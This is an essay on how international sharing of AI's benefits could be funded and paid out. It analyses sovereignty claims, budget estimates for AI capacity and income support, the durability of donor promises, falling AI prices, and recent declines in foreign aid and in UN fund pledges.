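# Paying for International AI Benefit-Sharing: Funding, Payouts and State Sovereignty

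## What AI benefit-sharing is and where state sovereignty comes in

International AI benefit-sharing refers to policies and proposals that would give people and governments outside the leading AI countries a share of the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence. Companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Those countries, the host states, stand to collect most of the profit, tax revenue and technical know-how. A benefit-sharing scheme would send some of this elsewhere as money, computing power or access to AI systems. Only small programmes of this kind exist so far, though larger ones have been proposed. Anyone designing a scheme has to decide where the money comes from and who gets it, and both decisions involve governments that guard their authority over taxes, spending and technology.

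*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines AI benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. This excludes ordinary commerce. Nigerians may gain when a California company sells chatbot subscriptions in Lagos, but the sale isn't an effort to share AI's benefits. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) also distinguishes deliberately created mechanisms from passive spread through markets. Dennis and colleagues concede that such mechanisms would be redundant if markets spread the benefits quickly enough. There is some evidence that they do, since people in more than 150 countries had downloaded free models such as Meta's Llama 2 by early 2025. But price can limit access. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus cost $240 everywhere, which was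 at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit-sharing more narrowly, as the fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing income, transferring technology and stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities. Sharing a model that helps its users make weapons would therefore not count as benefit-sharing, whereas under the definition of Dennis and colleagues it would count as benefit-sharing that raises risks. The broader definition is more useful for judging a payment scheme, because it leaves open whether the scheme does any good.

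### Forms and motives

A scheme can share the inputs to AI, the finished systems or the proceeds, which correspond roughly to the stages of making and selling AI.

The inputs are computing power (usually called "compute"), data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model. States could pay for a common pool of compute and grant time on it, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at the laboratory CERN. Sharing inputs does the most to help a country build its own AI. It is also expensive, and each input is worth little without the others. A data centre, for example, is little use to a country that has no engineers to use it.

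Access to finished AI systems spares the recipient the cost of developing them. It can come through an application, an API (an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the owner's servers) or open weights (a model's numerical parameters, which anyone may download and run). The owner can switch off an API but cannot recall weights that have been downloaded. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership that would acquire or develop models and supply them to societies that AI companies serve badly. The paper compares it to Gavi, the alliance that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries.

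Money is the most flexible of the three. A government can spend it on compute, model access or something unrelated to AI, such as rural clinics. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may therefore value it more than goods that cost the same. Companies could pay it out themselves, for instance under a windfall clause, a binding promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Or governments could tax AI profits and pass the revenue on through aid budgets or a global fund.

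Advocates of benefit-sharing have different goals. Many want growth and less poverty. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and automation could wipe out the advantage that poorer countries now have in labour-intensive work. Others want technological self-determination, which Dennis and colleagues describe as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its own values and interests, without undue outside control. Some goals are geopolitical. A host state may offer benefits in return for support on AI rules, markets for its companies, or a promise to follow safety standards. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that membership of their Collaborative could be the reward for joining a regime of such standards.

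These motives favour different forms of benefit-sharing. Someone who cares about poverty may be content with cash, while someone who cares about self-determination will ask for chips and training. A foreign ministry may prefer something it can take back. Dennis and colleagues point out that one side can see a feature as a fault and another can see it as a merit, as with leverage over the recipient.

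### Paying in and paying out

A scheme that shares money has a funding mechanism and a payout rule, which a designer can change separately. The funding mechanism determines who pays in, how much, and whether they may stop. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, sorts the income of international bodies into mandatory assessments on members, voluntary contributions, and money a body earns itself, for example by selling publications or charging for audits. The payout rule is the formula for who receives how much, in what form and on what conditions. Dennis and colleagues list unanswered questions like whether every state should get the same amount or amounts should depend on population, and whether the least developed countries should get more, or get it sooner.

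Funding a transfer and choosing its recipients are separate problems. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) calculates how productive AI would have to become, on the tasks it can automate, before the United States could afford a broad transfer worth 11% of GDP. If the public captured roughly 15% of the income from AI capital, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive on those tasks as it is today. If the public captured a third, the figure would fall to about 3.2 times. Nayebi deliberately leaves open who would receive the money. A country could therefore raise all the revenue it needs without having decided whether to share any of it with foreigners.

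A United Nations report on paying for AI capacity-building uses "financing" for every kind of financial resource, including loans, guarantees and equity, and "funding" only for contributions that nobody has to repay. When a government announces a billion dollars of AI financing for poorer countries, the money may therefore all be loans. Loans can still be worth having, but a loan shares much less than a grant of the same size.

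### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

Some offers go beyond income or services. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on what the US government might offer other states, distinguishes benefit-sharing in a narrow sense, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it. The United States would be sharing benefits in this narrow sense if it let an ally use its best model through an API while monitoring that use and keeping the ability to cut off access. Giving the ally an unmonitored copy of the same model would be power-sharing.

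The line between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurry, as acknowledged in the post. A large enough payment that the giver cannot revoke also gives the recipient power. But the distinction affects what states might agree to in return. Money or monitored access might persuade a state to adopt safety rules. According to the post, they probably would not persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because the United States could later break its word and keep the technology, leaving China with little in return. A concession of that size may require votes, security guarantees or control over the AI systems themselves.

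Voting power need not depend on how much a country contributes, though. Curl points to CERN, where each member has one vote whatever it pays, and suggests that an AI organisation could likewise give developing countries more say than they would have if votes were based on contributions.

### Four claims of sovereignty

In disputes over AI money, "sovereignty" can stand for four different claims, and a scheme that respects one of them may trample on another.

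The sovereignty claim defended most loudly at present is a host state's control over its companies and tax base. In January 2025 the White House issued a memorandum on the Global Tax Deal, an agreement on taxing multinational companies that about 140 countries had joined in 2021. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had brokered the deal. The memorandum objected to "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income" and presented withdrawal as a recovery of national sovereignty. A month later the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) threatened tariffs over digital services taxes, which other governments charge on the revenue of large online companies, and promised that no foreign government would "appropriate America's tax base". In June 2026 Americans for Tax Reform (2026) and allied groups urged the administration to eliminate these taxes, calling them "unconstitutional expropriation".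 None of these documents is about benefit-sharing, but an international charge on the revenue of frontier AI companies would fall on the same kind of firm and invite the same objection. Governments that levy digital services taxes could reply that they are exercising their own sovereignty, since the sales take place in their markets.

A donor's claim is narrower, concerning its parliament's right to decide each year what to spend. Curl observes that mandatory assessments are unpopular because members dislike recurring costs outside their direct control. In 2011, Greece's debt crisis left it to choose between funding its own research institutes and paying its CERN fees; CERN suspended the fees for a time and let Greece stay. A country that is both host and donor can make the two claims separately. Washington, for example, might be willing to tax American AI companies but not to commit next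 year's Congress to sending the proceeds abroad. In the tax dispute, too, the president directed that the previous administration's commitments would have no force unless Congress adopted them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OECD Global Tax Deal Has No Force In US, Trump Says* (2025).

Recipient governments claim control over spending within their borders. Dennis and colleagues consider it legitimate to worry about outsiders allocating resources within a country, especially when the sums are large. Direct cash transfers to citizens bypass the finance ministry, but paying through the ministry raises concerns about transparency and political interference. Conditions on the benefits can also restrict the recipient's choices, for example by requiring it to use only the provider's cloud services.

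Finally, any state, rich or poor, may want to possess powerful AI. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of Canada, where the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy and its compute fund are meant to support domestic AI-driven science and keep the resulting intellectual property and economic value in the country. The same paper suggests that states may come to treat scientific discoveries as strategic assets. Money can help a state acquire powerful AI only indirectly, since the government would have to use it to buy chips and hire engineers, which the terms of payment might forbid.

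Benefit-sharing can limit a state's control over AI development without limiting its control over public spending, and vice versa. Suppose a fund pays $500 million a year into a country's treasury, with no instructions on how to spend it, on condition that nobody there trains a frontier model without the fund's permission. The government has full control over the spending, but the country has given up the freedom to develop frontier AI on its own. Proposals for an AI project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments founded in 1964, involve a trade of this sort. If the fund dropped the condition and sent the money directly to citizens' phones, the country could build whatever AI it liked, but its government would not control how the money was spent.

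### What outsiders are due, and what sharing may cost them

Whether host states and their companies owe outsiders anything is a separate question from who controls what. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue on five grounds that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Human rights to such things as health and education may depend on technology that a few people control. Beneficence asks those who can do enormous good at small cost to do it. Place of birth shapes a person's chances in life more than almost anything else, and nobody earns it. Inventors draw on knowledge that humanity has built up over millennia, and AI companies draw on it at industrial scale. Finally, the rules of the world economy bind everyone and leave many people deprived, which gives those who profit from the system a duty to help repair it.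 Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that each ground has a weakness. For example, the argument from rights no longer applies once people's basic needs are met, and the argument from beneficence depends on what counts as a small cost when the systems are so expensive to build. They therefore rely on the overlap between the grounds. Their conclusion allows inventors a larger return than other people and rejects only a moral claim to exclusive benefit. Free access, subsidised access or redistributed profits could all satisfy it. The claim to benefit is distinct from any right to a say in how the technology is governed, so the argument supports benefit-sharing without settling the case for power-sharing. Because the claim belongs to individual people, a government that insists on handling the money itself needs some further argument.

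Critics doubt that benefit-sharing would make recipient countries more independent. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and that talk of "benefits" seems to deny the extraction that produced the profits. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds a "systemic technological dependency" already in place, with countries outside the West having to adopt systems that foreign firms designed for other conditions. *The Principle of Shared Utilization of Benefits* predicts the same for the global South if present trends continue, though it proposes fairer and more participatory benefit-sharing as the remedy. Dennis and colleagues describe how sharing could lead to coercion. Once a country runs its public services on a foreign model, the host state could threaten to withdraw the model unless the country adopts some policy. Wiaterek and Snoeij cite genetic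 resources and outer space as precedents. Poorer countries usually don't get the pandemic products that research on their samples makes possible, and most countries have been left behind in space despite the promise of benefit for all humankind. In both cases countries did not receive the benefits, which is a different problem from relying too heavily on benefits they did receive. The risk of coercion is clearest when the benefit is model access that the provider can revoke. Cash carries less risk because a country keeps the roads and clinics it has already paid for, although a government that relies on next year's payment is open to the same threat. Wiaterek and Snoeij look to bargaining power for a remedy. They suggest that India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, might demand the means to build frontier systems locally as well as access to them.

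## Working out how large and how lasting the budget must be

How much money a benefit-sharing scheme needs depends on what it is for. A few billion dollars might give the least prepared countries a basic capacity to use AI. Adding a dollar a day to the incomes of the world's poorest people would cost about a hundred times as much, every year. Paying states not to develop frontier AI has no obvious price, because the sum depends on what each government thinks it is giving up.

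### The cost of basic AI capacity

One way to estimate the cost is to look at what comparable bodies spend. Curl reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations, sorted them by function, and estimated the yearly cost of an AI organisation performing each function. Building scientific consensus is the cheapest, at $5 million to $50 million. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, has a budget of about $10 million. Enforcing standards would cost $50 million to $500 million. Benefit-sharing and joint research are the most expensive, at $1 billion to $10 billion each.

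The global health organisations Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria have multibillion-dollar budgets because vaccines and diagnostic equipment are expensive. Curl thinks AI benefits could be much cheaper to share, since a fund might only have to subsidise access to existing models or lightly adapt them to local needs. But some regions lack reliable internet access, and Curl warns that providing it would quickly raise the total cost.

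Curl calls these budgets "imperfect proxies". They show what donors agreed to pay, which may be far less than the work required. If governments underfund vaccines, an estimate for AI based on vaccine budgets will be too low as well. The range is also very wide, from $1 billion to $10 billion a year, or about 15 cents to $1.50 for each of the roughly 6.5 billion people in low- and middle-income countries.

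Computing costs have also risen sharply since Curl wrote in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts computing and infrastructure costs at the AI company Anthropic at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone. The top of Curl's range would therefore cover about three months of one company's computing. Curl already doubted that an international body could match the private sector, and pointed instead to the Allen Institute for AI, which did cutting-edge research while spending only $30 million a year on compute. A budget of $1 billion to $10 billion is plausible for access, training and local adaptation. It would not pay for a frontier model, and Curl did not intend it to cover cash transfers or compensation.

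The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) starts from what countries lack and sorts them into five tiers of "AI maturity". In tier 0, electricity and internet connections are unreliable, hardly anyone has AI expertise, and the government has no workable AI strategy. Countries in tier 4 train their own large models. The report proposes a Global Fund for AI that would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, where universities or ministries have some basic computing power, a small pool of specialists exists, and hospitals, schools or farms are trying out early applications. To reach tier 1, a country needs what the report calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity in skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy and some international collaboration.

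The Secretary-General puts the fund's initial size at $1 billion to $3 billion, to support a group of countries over two to four years. The report gives no costing by country, but the Secretary-General expects the minimum capacity to be of similar scale everywhere at first, which allows a rough check. Most of the fund's early recipients are expected to be least developed, landlocked or small island states, of which the report counts 92. Split equally among all 92, $3 billion would give each country about $33 million, or about $8 million a year over four years, and $1 billion would give each about $11 million in total. Sums like these could plausibly pay for a national AI centre, rented cloud computing and training courses, but would cover little of the cost of a power grid. A smaller group of countries could receive more each.

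Three billion dollars divided among 6.5 billion people is a one-time payment of 46 cents each. That is not a reason to reject a fund that pays for shared facilities, but it does mean that nobody should present such a fund as a way of distributing the wealth that AI creates.

How much of the budget must be new money depends on what others already provide, and the headline figures for that are misleading. In April 2025 African leaders proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, twenty times the top of the Secretary-General's range. But the United Nations report warns that many recent announcements are preliminary and that several came without a clear source of funding. Much of the promised money is also reserved for one country or region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, there might still be nothing for 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, ten of which are among the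 least developed.

*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) lists other commitments, but they differ too much in kind to be added together. Current AI, a coalition of governments, philanthropies and companies, began with a $400 million endowment for public datasets and open-source tools. Rwanda and the Gates Foundation announced $7.5 million for a hub to spread AI in health, farming and education. Microsoft is investing $1.7 billion in Indonesia. The Rwandan hub is a development project, whereas a company that invests in Indonesia normally expects to earn its money back from customers. Microsoft's investment may do Indonesians a great deal of good, but a fund can't count it as money available for sharing.

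### The cost of supporting incomes

An income scheme is easier to cost because the main inputs are the number of people and the amount each receives. The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people lived in extreme poverty in 2024, defined as living on less than $3 a day after adjusting for local prices. Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026) gives 811 million, citing the Bank's latest poverty report. Paying 800 million people a dollar a day would cost $292 billion a year, so Curl's upper figure of $10 billion would cover less than two weeks.

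Donors might want to pay this sum from an endowment, investing a pot of money and spending only the returns. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would need to hold about $7.3 trillion, around 7% of what the world produces in a year. Its investments would also have to earn 4% a year on top of inflation, or the daily dollar would buy less and less.

The dollar-a-day sum optimistically assumes that the scheme can find the 800 million and pay nobody else. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Governments do not know how much most poor households consume. Surveys typically reach between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 people, and if payments depended on the answers, families would have a reason to understate what they have. Programmes therefore predict a household's living standard from things officials can check, such as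 what its house is made of. These predictions are often wrong, so some money goes to people who don't need it, and some poor households need larger payments to allow for error.

Using surveys from 23 countries that are home to half of the world's poor, Sahoo and colleagues estimated that the cheapest feasible set of payments that would cut extreme poverty from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year. This is 5.5 times the resulting reduction in the poor's total shortfall below the poverty line, so imperfect information accounts for most of the cost. A universal basic income in the same countries would cost roughly $900 billion a year, so the targeted payments would cost 19% as much. Extrapolated to the whole world, targeted payments would cost about 0.3% of global GDP, or roughly $318 billion a year according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

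This figure is so close to $292 billion partly by luck. A draft of the paper from October 2025 used an older, lower poverty line of $2.15 a day and put the worldwide cost at $335 billion. In the 19 countries which that draft covered, Sahoo and colleagues found that switching to the $3 line raised the cost by half. If the same held everywhere, the worldwide cost would be about $500 billion. A simpler rule, paying every eligible household the same amount instead of paying more to those who seem poorer, raised the cost by 35%. All these figures leave out the cost of delivering the money.

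Recipient governments could cover some of the cost from their own taxes, though most would probably need help from abroad. The draft's estimate of $335 billion is slightly less than the total aid OECD members gave in 2023, before recent cuts. The estimate also assumes that donors don't take money from existing programmes to pay for the new one, so an AI-funded income floor would amount to a second aid system about as large as the first.

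### The price of restraint

Neither method works for a scheme that pays states to refrain from building frontier AI. Such a payment has to compete with a state's outside option, which is what it could expect if it stayed out of the agreement. That has little to do with how many poor people live there, and is likely to grow with the size of the economy and the government's technical ambitions. If a country with a GDP of $2 trillion held out for half a percent of it each year, that country alone would cost the scheme $10 billion a year.

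Many governments would have less to give up, because an independent attempt at frontier AI is moving further out of reach for most countries. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year. A designer who cared only about restraint would therefore spend most of the budget on a handful of middle-sized powers with capital and engineers, and little on Malawi or Niger, while someone who cared about poverty would do the reverse. A single scheme meant to do both needs a budget that covers both sums, because a dollar that buys restraint from a fairly rich country does very little for the poor.

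### Putting a number on durability

A yearly figure doesn't indicate how long the payments will last. Ten billion dollars a year is worth much less if a legislature may cancel it next spring than if it is guaranteed permanently, and the difference is simple to calculate.

Suppose a government expects a payment T every year, starting a year from now. It discounts future money at a rate r, so that a dollar next year is worth 1/(1 + r) dollars today. After each payment there is a chance h that the payments stop for ever. The second payment then arrives with probability 1 − h, the third with probability (1 − h)², and so on. The value today of the whole stream is

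T/(1 + r) + T(1 − h)/(1 + r)² + T(1 − h)²/(1 + r)³ + … = T/(r + h).

The yearly chance that payments will stop acts like an addition to the interest rate. At a 4% interest rate, $10 billion a year is worth $250 billion if it is certain to continue. If there is a 10% chance each year that it will stop, it is worth $10 billion divided by 0.14, or about $71 billion.

| Yearly chance of stopping | Average number of payments | Value today of $10 billion a year | Certain yearly payment worth the same |
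|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no end | $250 billion | $10 billion |
| 2% | 50 | $167 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 5% | 20 | $111 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 10% | 10 | $71 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 20% | 5 | $42 billion | $1.7 billion |

A donor with a 10% chance of stopping each year would have to promise $35 billion a year to match a reliable donor's $10 billion. Even a 2% annual risk reduces the value of a promise by a third, so a recipient has good reason to worry about risks that seem small in any one year.

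A 10% chance of collapse each year is equivalent to a 27% chance at each three-yearly replenishment, the fundraising round in which donors make new pledges, so it may be less pessimistic than it sounds. Some organisations don't have pledges that last from one round to the next. Curl notes that over three-quarters of the World Health Organization's budget consists of voluntary contributions, which donors can withdraw at any time.

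Velasco and colleagues studied nine global funds and recommend replenishments every three to five years, plus a reserve that covers 12 months of planned spending. They offer these as hypotheses drawn from other fields, since nobody has tested them on AI. In the example above, a reserve that makes one more payment after the donors withdraw would raise the value of the promise from $71 billion to about $78 billion. The reserve gives a recipient a year to adjust, which may keep a programme from closing partway through its work, but it does little to make the promise last.

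Binding donors for a fixed period does more. The United Nations report describes bonds that fund Gavi's vaccine programmes and are backed by legally binding 10- to 20-year pledges from donor countries. Twenty guaranteed yearly payments of $10 billion are worth $136 billion today at a 4% discount rate, nearly twice as much as an open-ended promise with a 10% risk of ending each year. Even ten such payments, worth $81 billion, exceed the value of that promise, so a recipient should prefer a decade of guaranteed payments to a vague commitment that donors call permanent.

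An endowment removes the need for donors to keep giving, but somebody has to provide the capital first. Paying $10 billion a year for ever at 4% takes $250 billion, which is also the value of the certain promise. Small endowments produce very little. If Current AI spent 4% of its $400 million each year, that would be $16 million. A government could also freeze or seize an endowment's assets.

The formula is a simplification. Donors often cut a contribution without ending it, and the risk probably changes from year to year with elections and recessions. Recessions are a particular problem because they may shrink the donors' budgets and the recipient's own revenue at the same time. The discount rate also varies between governments. One that has to borrow at 10% would value the certain stream at $100 billion and the risky one at $50 billion, so the risk reduces the value by half, compared with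 more than two-thirds for a government that discounts at 4%. A government that urgently needs cash may therefore reasonably accept an unreliable promise that a more patient one would turn down.

How much it matters that funding lasts also depends on its purpose. The Secretary-General suggests that the Global Fund for AI could be time-limited, with an exit strategy once it has met its goals. That makes sense for some of its spending. A country keeps its dataset after the grant ends, though it may not keep its skills, which need constant updating, according to the same report. When income support ends, families that relied on it lose the money at once. Payments for restraint are the hardest case, because a state that has stayed out of frontier AI for ten years can start building when the payments stop but can't recover the lost time.

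### Whether cheap AI makes a large budget unnecessary

A serious objection to this budgeting is that the market may spread AI faster than any fund could. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on AI tests had fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

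This drop in price greatly reduces the budget needed for a scheme that pays for access to models. A fund that bought answers to a billion such questions a day for people in poorer countries would have needed about $110 billion a year at o3's price. At Luna's price it would need about $146 million, which a single philanthropist could easily afford.

Open models strengthen the objection. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. If that continues, anyone with a good gaming computer will be able to run a model as capable as today's best within a year, without paying a developer. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that many developing countries are already deep in debt and have little room for costly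 AI industrial policies, but can still adopt the technology by governing better and making it easier for businesses to use it.

The price evidence needs some qualification. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) draws on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and Roodman and Bye call such tests an imperfect proxy for AI's market price. Estimates also vary widely with the method and the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier studies with yearly declines from about threefold to a thousandfold. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so part of the decline may be a subsidy from investors that could end. The price of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, at a rate of 75-fold a year when that level is new but 4.7-fold a year two years later.

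What customers pay has fallen more slowly. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from the payments company Ramp on the price per million tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. American businesses paid $1.15 at the peak in March 2026 and 68 cents by September. This 41% drop in about six months would be roughly threefold a year if it continued. Part of the drop came from customers switching to simpler models, so the price of the best AI may have fallen less. A fund that promised poorer countries the best model available, rather than a fixed level of performance, couldn't count on its costs falling 13-fold a year.

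Still, even a threefold yearly fall would soon make basic access cheap, so the objection succeeds against any large, permanent budget for ordinary model subscriptions. It is much weaker against the other budget items, because a cheap model is useless to someone who can't reach it. ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people are still offline. Drawing on the agency's figures, Wang (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, reports that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, against 32% in low-income countries, where only 57% of those aged ten or over own a mobile phone. The open model on a home graphics card is even harder to reach, since it requires a computer and steady electricity.

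About 97% of the world's population lives within range of at least a 3G mobile signal, and 24% is offline, so at most an eighth of the people offline are out of range. Most of the others must be offline for other reasons, such as the price of a phone and a data plan, a lack of skills, or no interest in what the internet offers. Building more phone masts or cutting the price of AI further, from a hundredth of a cent to a thousandth, would do little for them.

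Falling AI prices can raise the cost of an income scheme, because they could hasten the loss of poorer countries' advantage in cheap labour. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, warns about this loss. Suppose a typist in Dhaka processes forms for a British insurer for a living. A 13-fold cut in the price of AI makes the typist's chatbot cheaper, but also gives the insurer a stronger reason to cancel the contract. Free access to the same model would replace the lost wages only if the typist found other paid work to do with it.

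UNCTAD warns of this danger but does not estimate the loss, which could be small if new work appears quickly. That makes it risky to fix an income budget now for the next twenty years. A scheme could instead start with the people who are already poor, whose numbers are known, and raise its payments if wages or export earnings in recipient countries fall as AI spreads. Donors would then have to accept a bill they cannot predict.

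## Judging whether governments will keep giving

Most proposals for sharing AI's gains would rely on the governments that already fund foreign aid, and often on the same budgets. The history of aid is therefore the best evidence of how long such payments might last. It covers more than sixty years and several recessions, and until 2024 it looked fairly reassuring.

### The record of foreign aid

Since 1970 the UN has asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of their national income on aid. The target isn't binding, and some donors never adopted it. In 2023 only five of the 31 countries on the OECD's committee of donors met it: Denmark, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden. Germany has since fallen below it. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), the committee's donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined income. At 0.7%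 they would have given about $470 billion. The shortfall, about $295 billion, would pay 800 million people roughly a dollar a day for a year. Rich countries could therefore have afforded a very large transfer without AI, but they chose to spend the money on other things.

In 2024 the same group gave $215.1 billion, or 0.34% of income, according to the OECD (2026). Aid fell by 23.1% in 2025 after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, the largest drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, accounting for three-quarters of the fall. The other donors together cut theirs by 8% or 9%. A fund that drew on every donor in proportion to its aid would have lost nearly a quarter of its income, while one that had never relied on American money would have lost less than a tenth. Having many donors gave only partial protection, because 26 of the 34 made cuts at once, including, for the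 first time, all five of the largest.

Few people would have predicted this from the earlier record. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) reports that aid grew by 38% across the two oil shocks of the 1970s and by 20% during the debt crises of 1982 to 1990. Aid also rose through the 2008 financial crisis, despite a dip in 2011 and 2012. Donors spent more during the pandemic and more again after Russia invaded Ukraine. The only time aid fell for three years running was from 1992 to 1995, just after the Cold War.

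A second run of three annual falls in aid is now almost certain. In June 2026 the OECD projected that aid would fall a further 6.9% that year, and expected it to be 9.9% below its 2025 level in 2028, at 0.21% of national income. Aid may fall further than that. Two months earlier the OECD had projected falls of 5.8% and 6.6%, and the cut in 2025 was also larger than it had forecast. Eleven of the 34 donors did not answer its survey of spending plans. Where it has no figures for later years, it assumes that a donor will keep giving the same share of income as in 2025.

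A slow decline can cost a recipient as much as a risk of sudden collapse. If a payment T shrinks by a fraction g each year and the discount rate is r, its value today is T/(r + g). The same formula applies to a level payment with a yearly chance g of stopping. The OECD's projection for 2025 to 2028 implies a decline of about 3.4% a year. If that decline continued, a promise that starts at $10 billion a year would be worth about $135 billion at a 4% discount rate, compared with $250 billion if payments stayed level. Even a recipient that trusted its donors never to stop paying would lose almost half the value.

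The headline totals also include money that never leaves the donor country. Governments may count the cost of housing refugees at home during their first year, and in 2025 they counted $23 billion, or 13.2% of all aid. These costs account for part of Spain's 10.7% increase in aid. An AI scheme would need a stricter definition, or a government could meet its commitment by buying chatbot subscriptions from domestic companies at list price and counting them as aid.

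### Funds that must ask again every few years

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and the vaccine alliance Gavi are the usual models for an AI fund. Both depend on replenishments, the periodic rounds in which donors pledge money, and both raised less than their targets in 2025.

| Replenishment | Target | Pledged | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund, 2022 | $18 billion | $15.7 billion | 87% |
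| Global Fund, November 2025 | $18 billion | $11.34 billion | 63% |
| Gavi, June 2025 | $11.9 billion | just over $9 billion | about 76% |

The 2025 figures are the totals pledged at the summits. Late pledges can add to them, as they did in 2022, when the Global Fund had only $14.25 billion at the close of its conference, but they would have to add a great deal to close these gaps. The United States, until then one of Gavi's main donors, announced during Gavi's summit that it would stop contributing.

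These funds have nevertheless lasted. The Global Fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, according to the United Nations, an average of nearly $3 billion a year. Its donors kept paying to fight disease in other countries through a financial crisis and several changes of government in every major donor country, which suggests that donors don't always lose interest. But a fund can survive for decades without giving its recipients a steady income. A clinic that planned its drug purchases around the 2022 funding round can't cover them with the smaller amount raised in 2025.

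The World Health Organization shows the risk of relying on a single donor for much of the money. Over three-quarters of its budget comes from voluntary contributions, many of which donors earmark for projects they have chosen. In January 2025 the United States, the organization's largest donor, announced that it would leave. Four months later the remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion they had planned, and agreed to pay more in compulsory dues.

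### What has become of the money for AI

Funding for AI capacity has a much shorter history, which consists mostly of requests for money. An announcement states what somebody hopes to raise, a pledge is a donor's promise to give a stated sum, and a disbursement is money that has reached a recipient.

The idea of a UN fund goes back to September 2024, when an advisory body to the Secretary-General concluded that no existing global fund had the scale or mandate to give every country a minimum of AI capacity. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted that month, governments only asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" and did not agree to create a fund. The Compact also stressed investment from companies and philanthropists. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, which tracks this part of the Compact, lists a single milestone, submitting a report, and marks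 it as completed, so a government can have kept its whole promise on AI financing without spending anything.

That report, published in July 2025, suggested $1 billion to $3 billion. In February 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose the upper figure at a summit in New Delhi. "Our target is $3 billion," he said, as quoted in UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026), adding that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The comparison shows that the sum is affordable, but not who will pay it.

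By July, when the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Guterres was calling public support for AI capacity in developing countries "a rounding error" next to private investment. Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that more than 20 countries had backed a network for exchange and cooperation on AI capacity, though joining it is not a pledge of money. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* says the summary noted calls for greater investment in computing power, data and skills, and mentioned a second meeting in May 2027.

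In November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Its closing declaration urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Guterres told reporters that the "global fund proposed is aiming at three billion dollars", according to Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026). More than two years after the advisory body's report, the fund was still a proposal, and no government or company appears to have pledged or paid money to it.

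The fund may also be about to lose its main advocate. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes. He told the Bridgetown press conference that the General Assembly had proposed the fund, but Verum Signal found that the proposal had come from the Secretary-General. His successor will therefore have no obligation to raise the money, as they would if the Assembly had created the fund.

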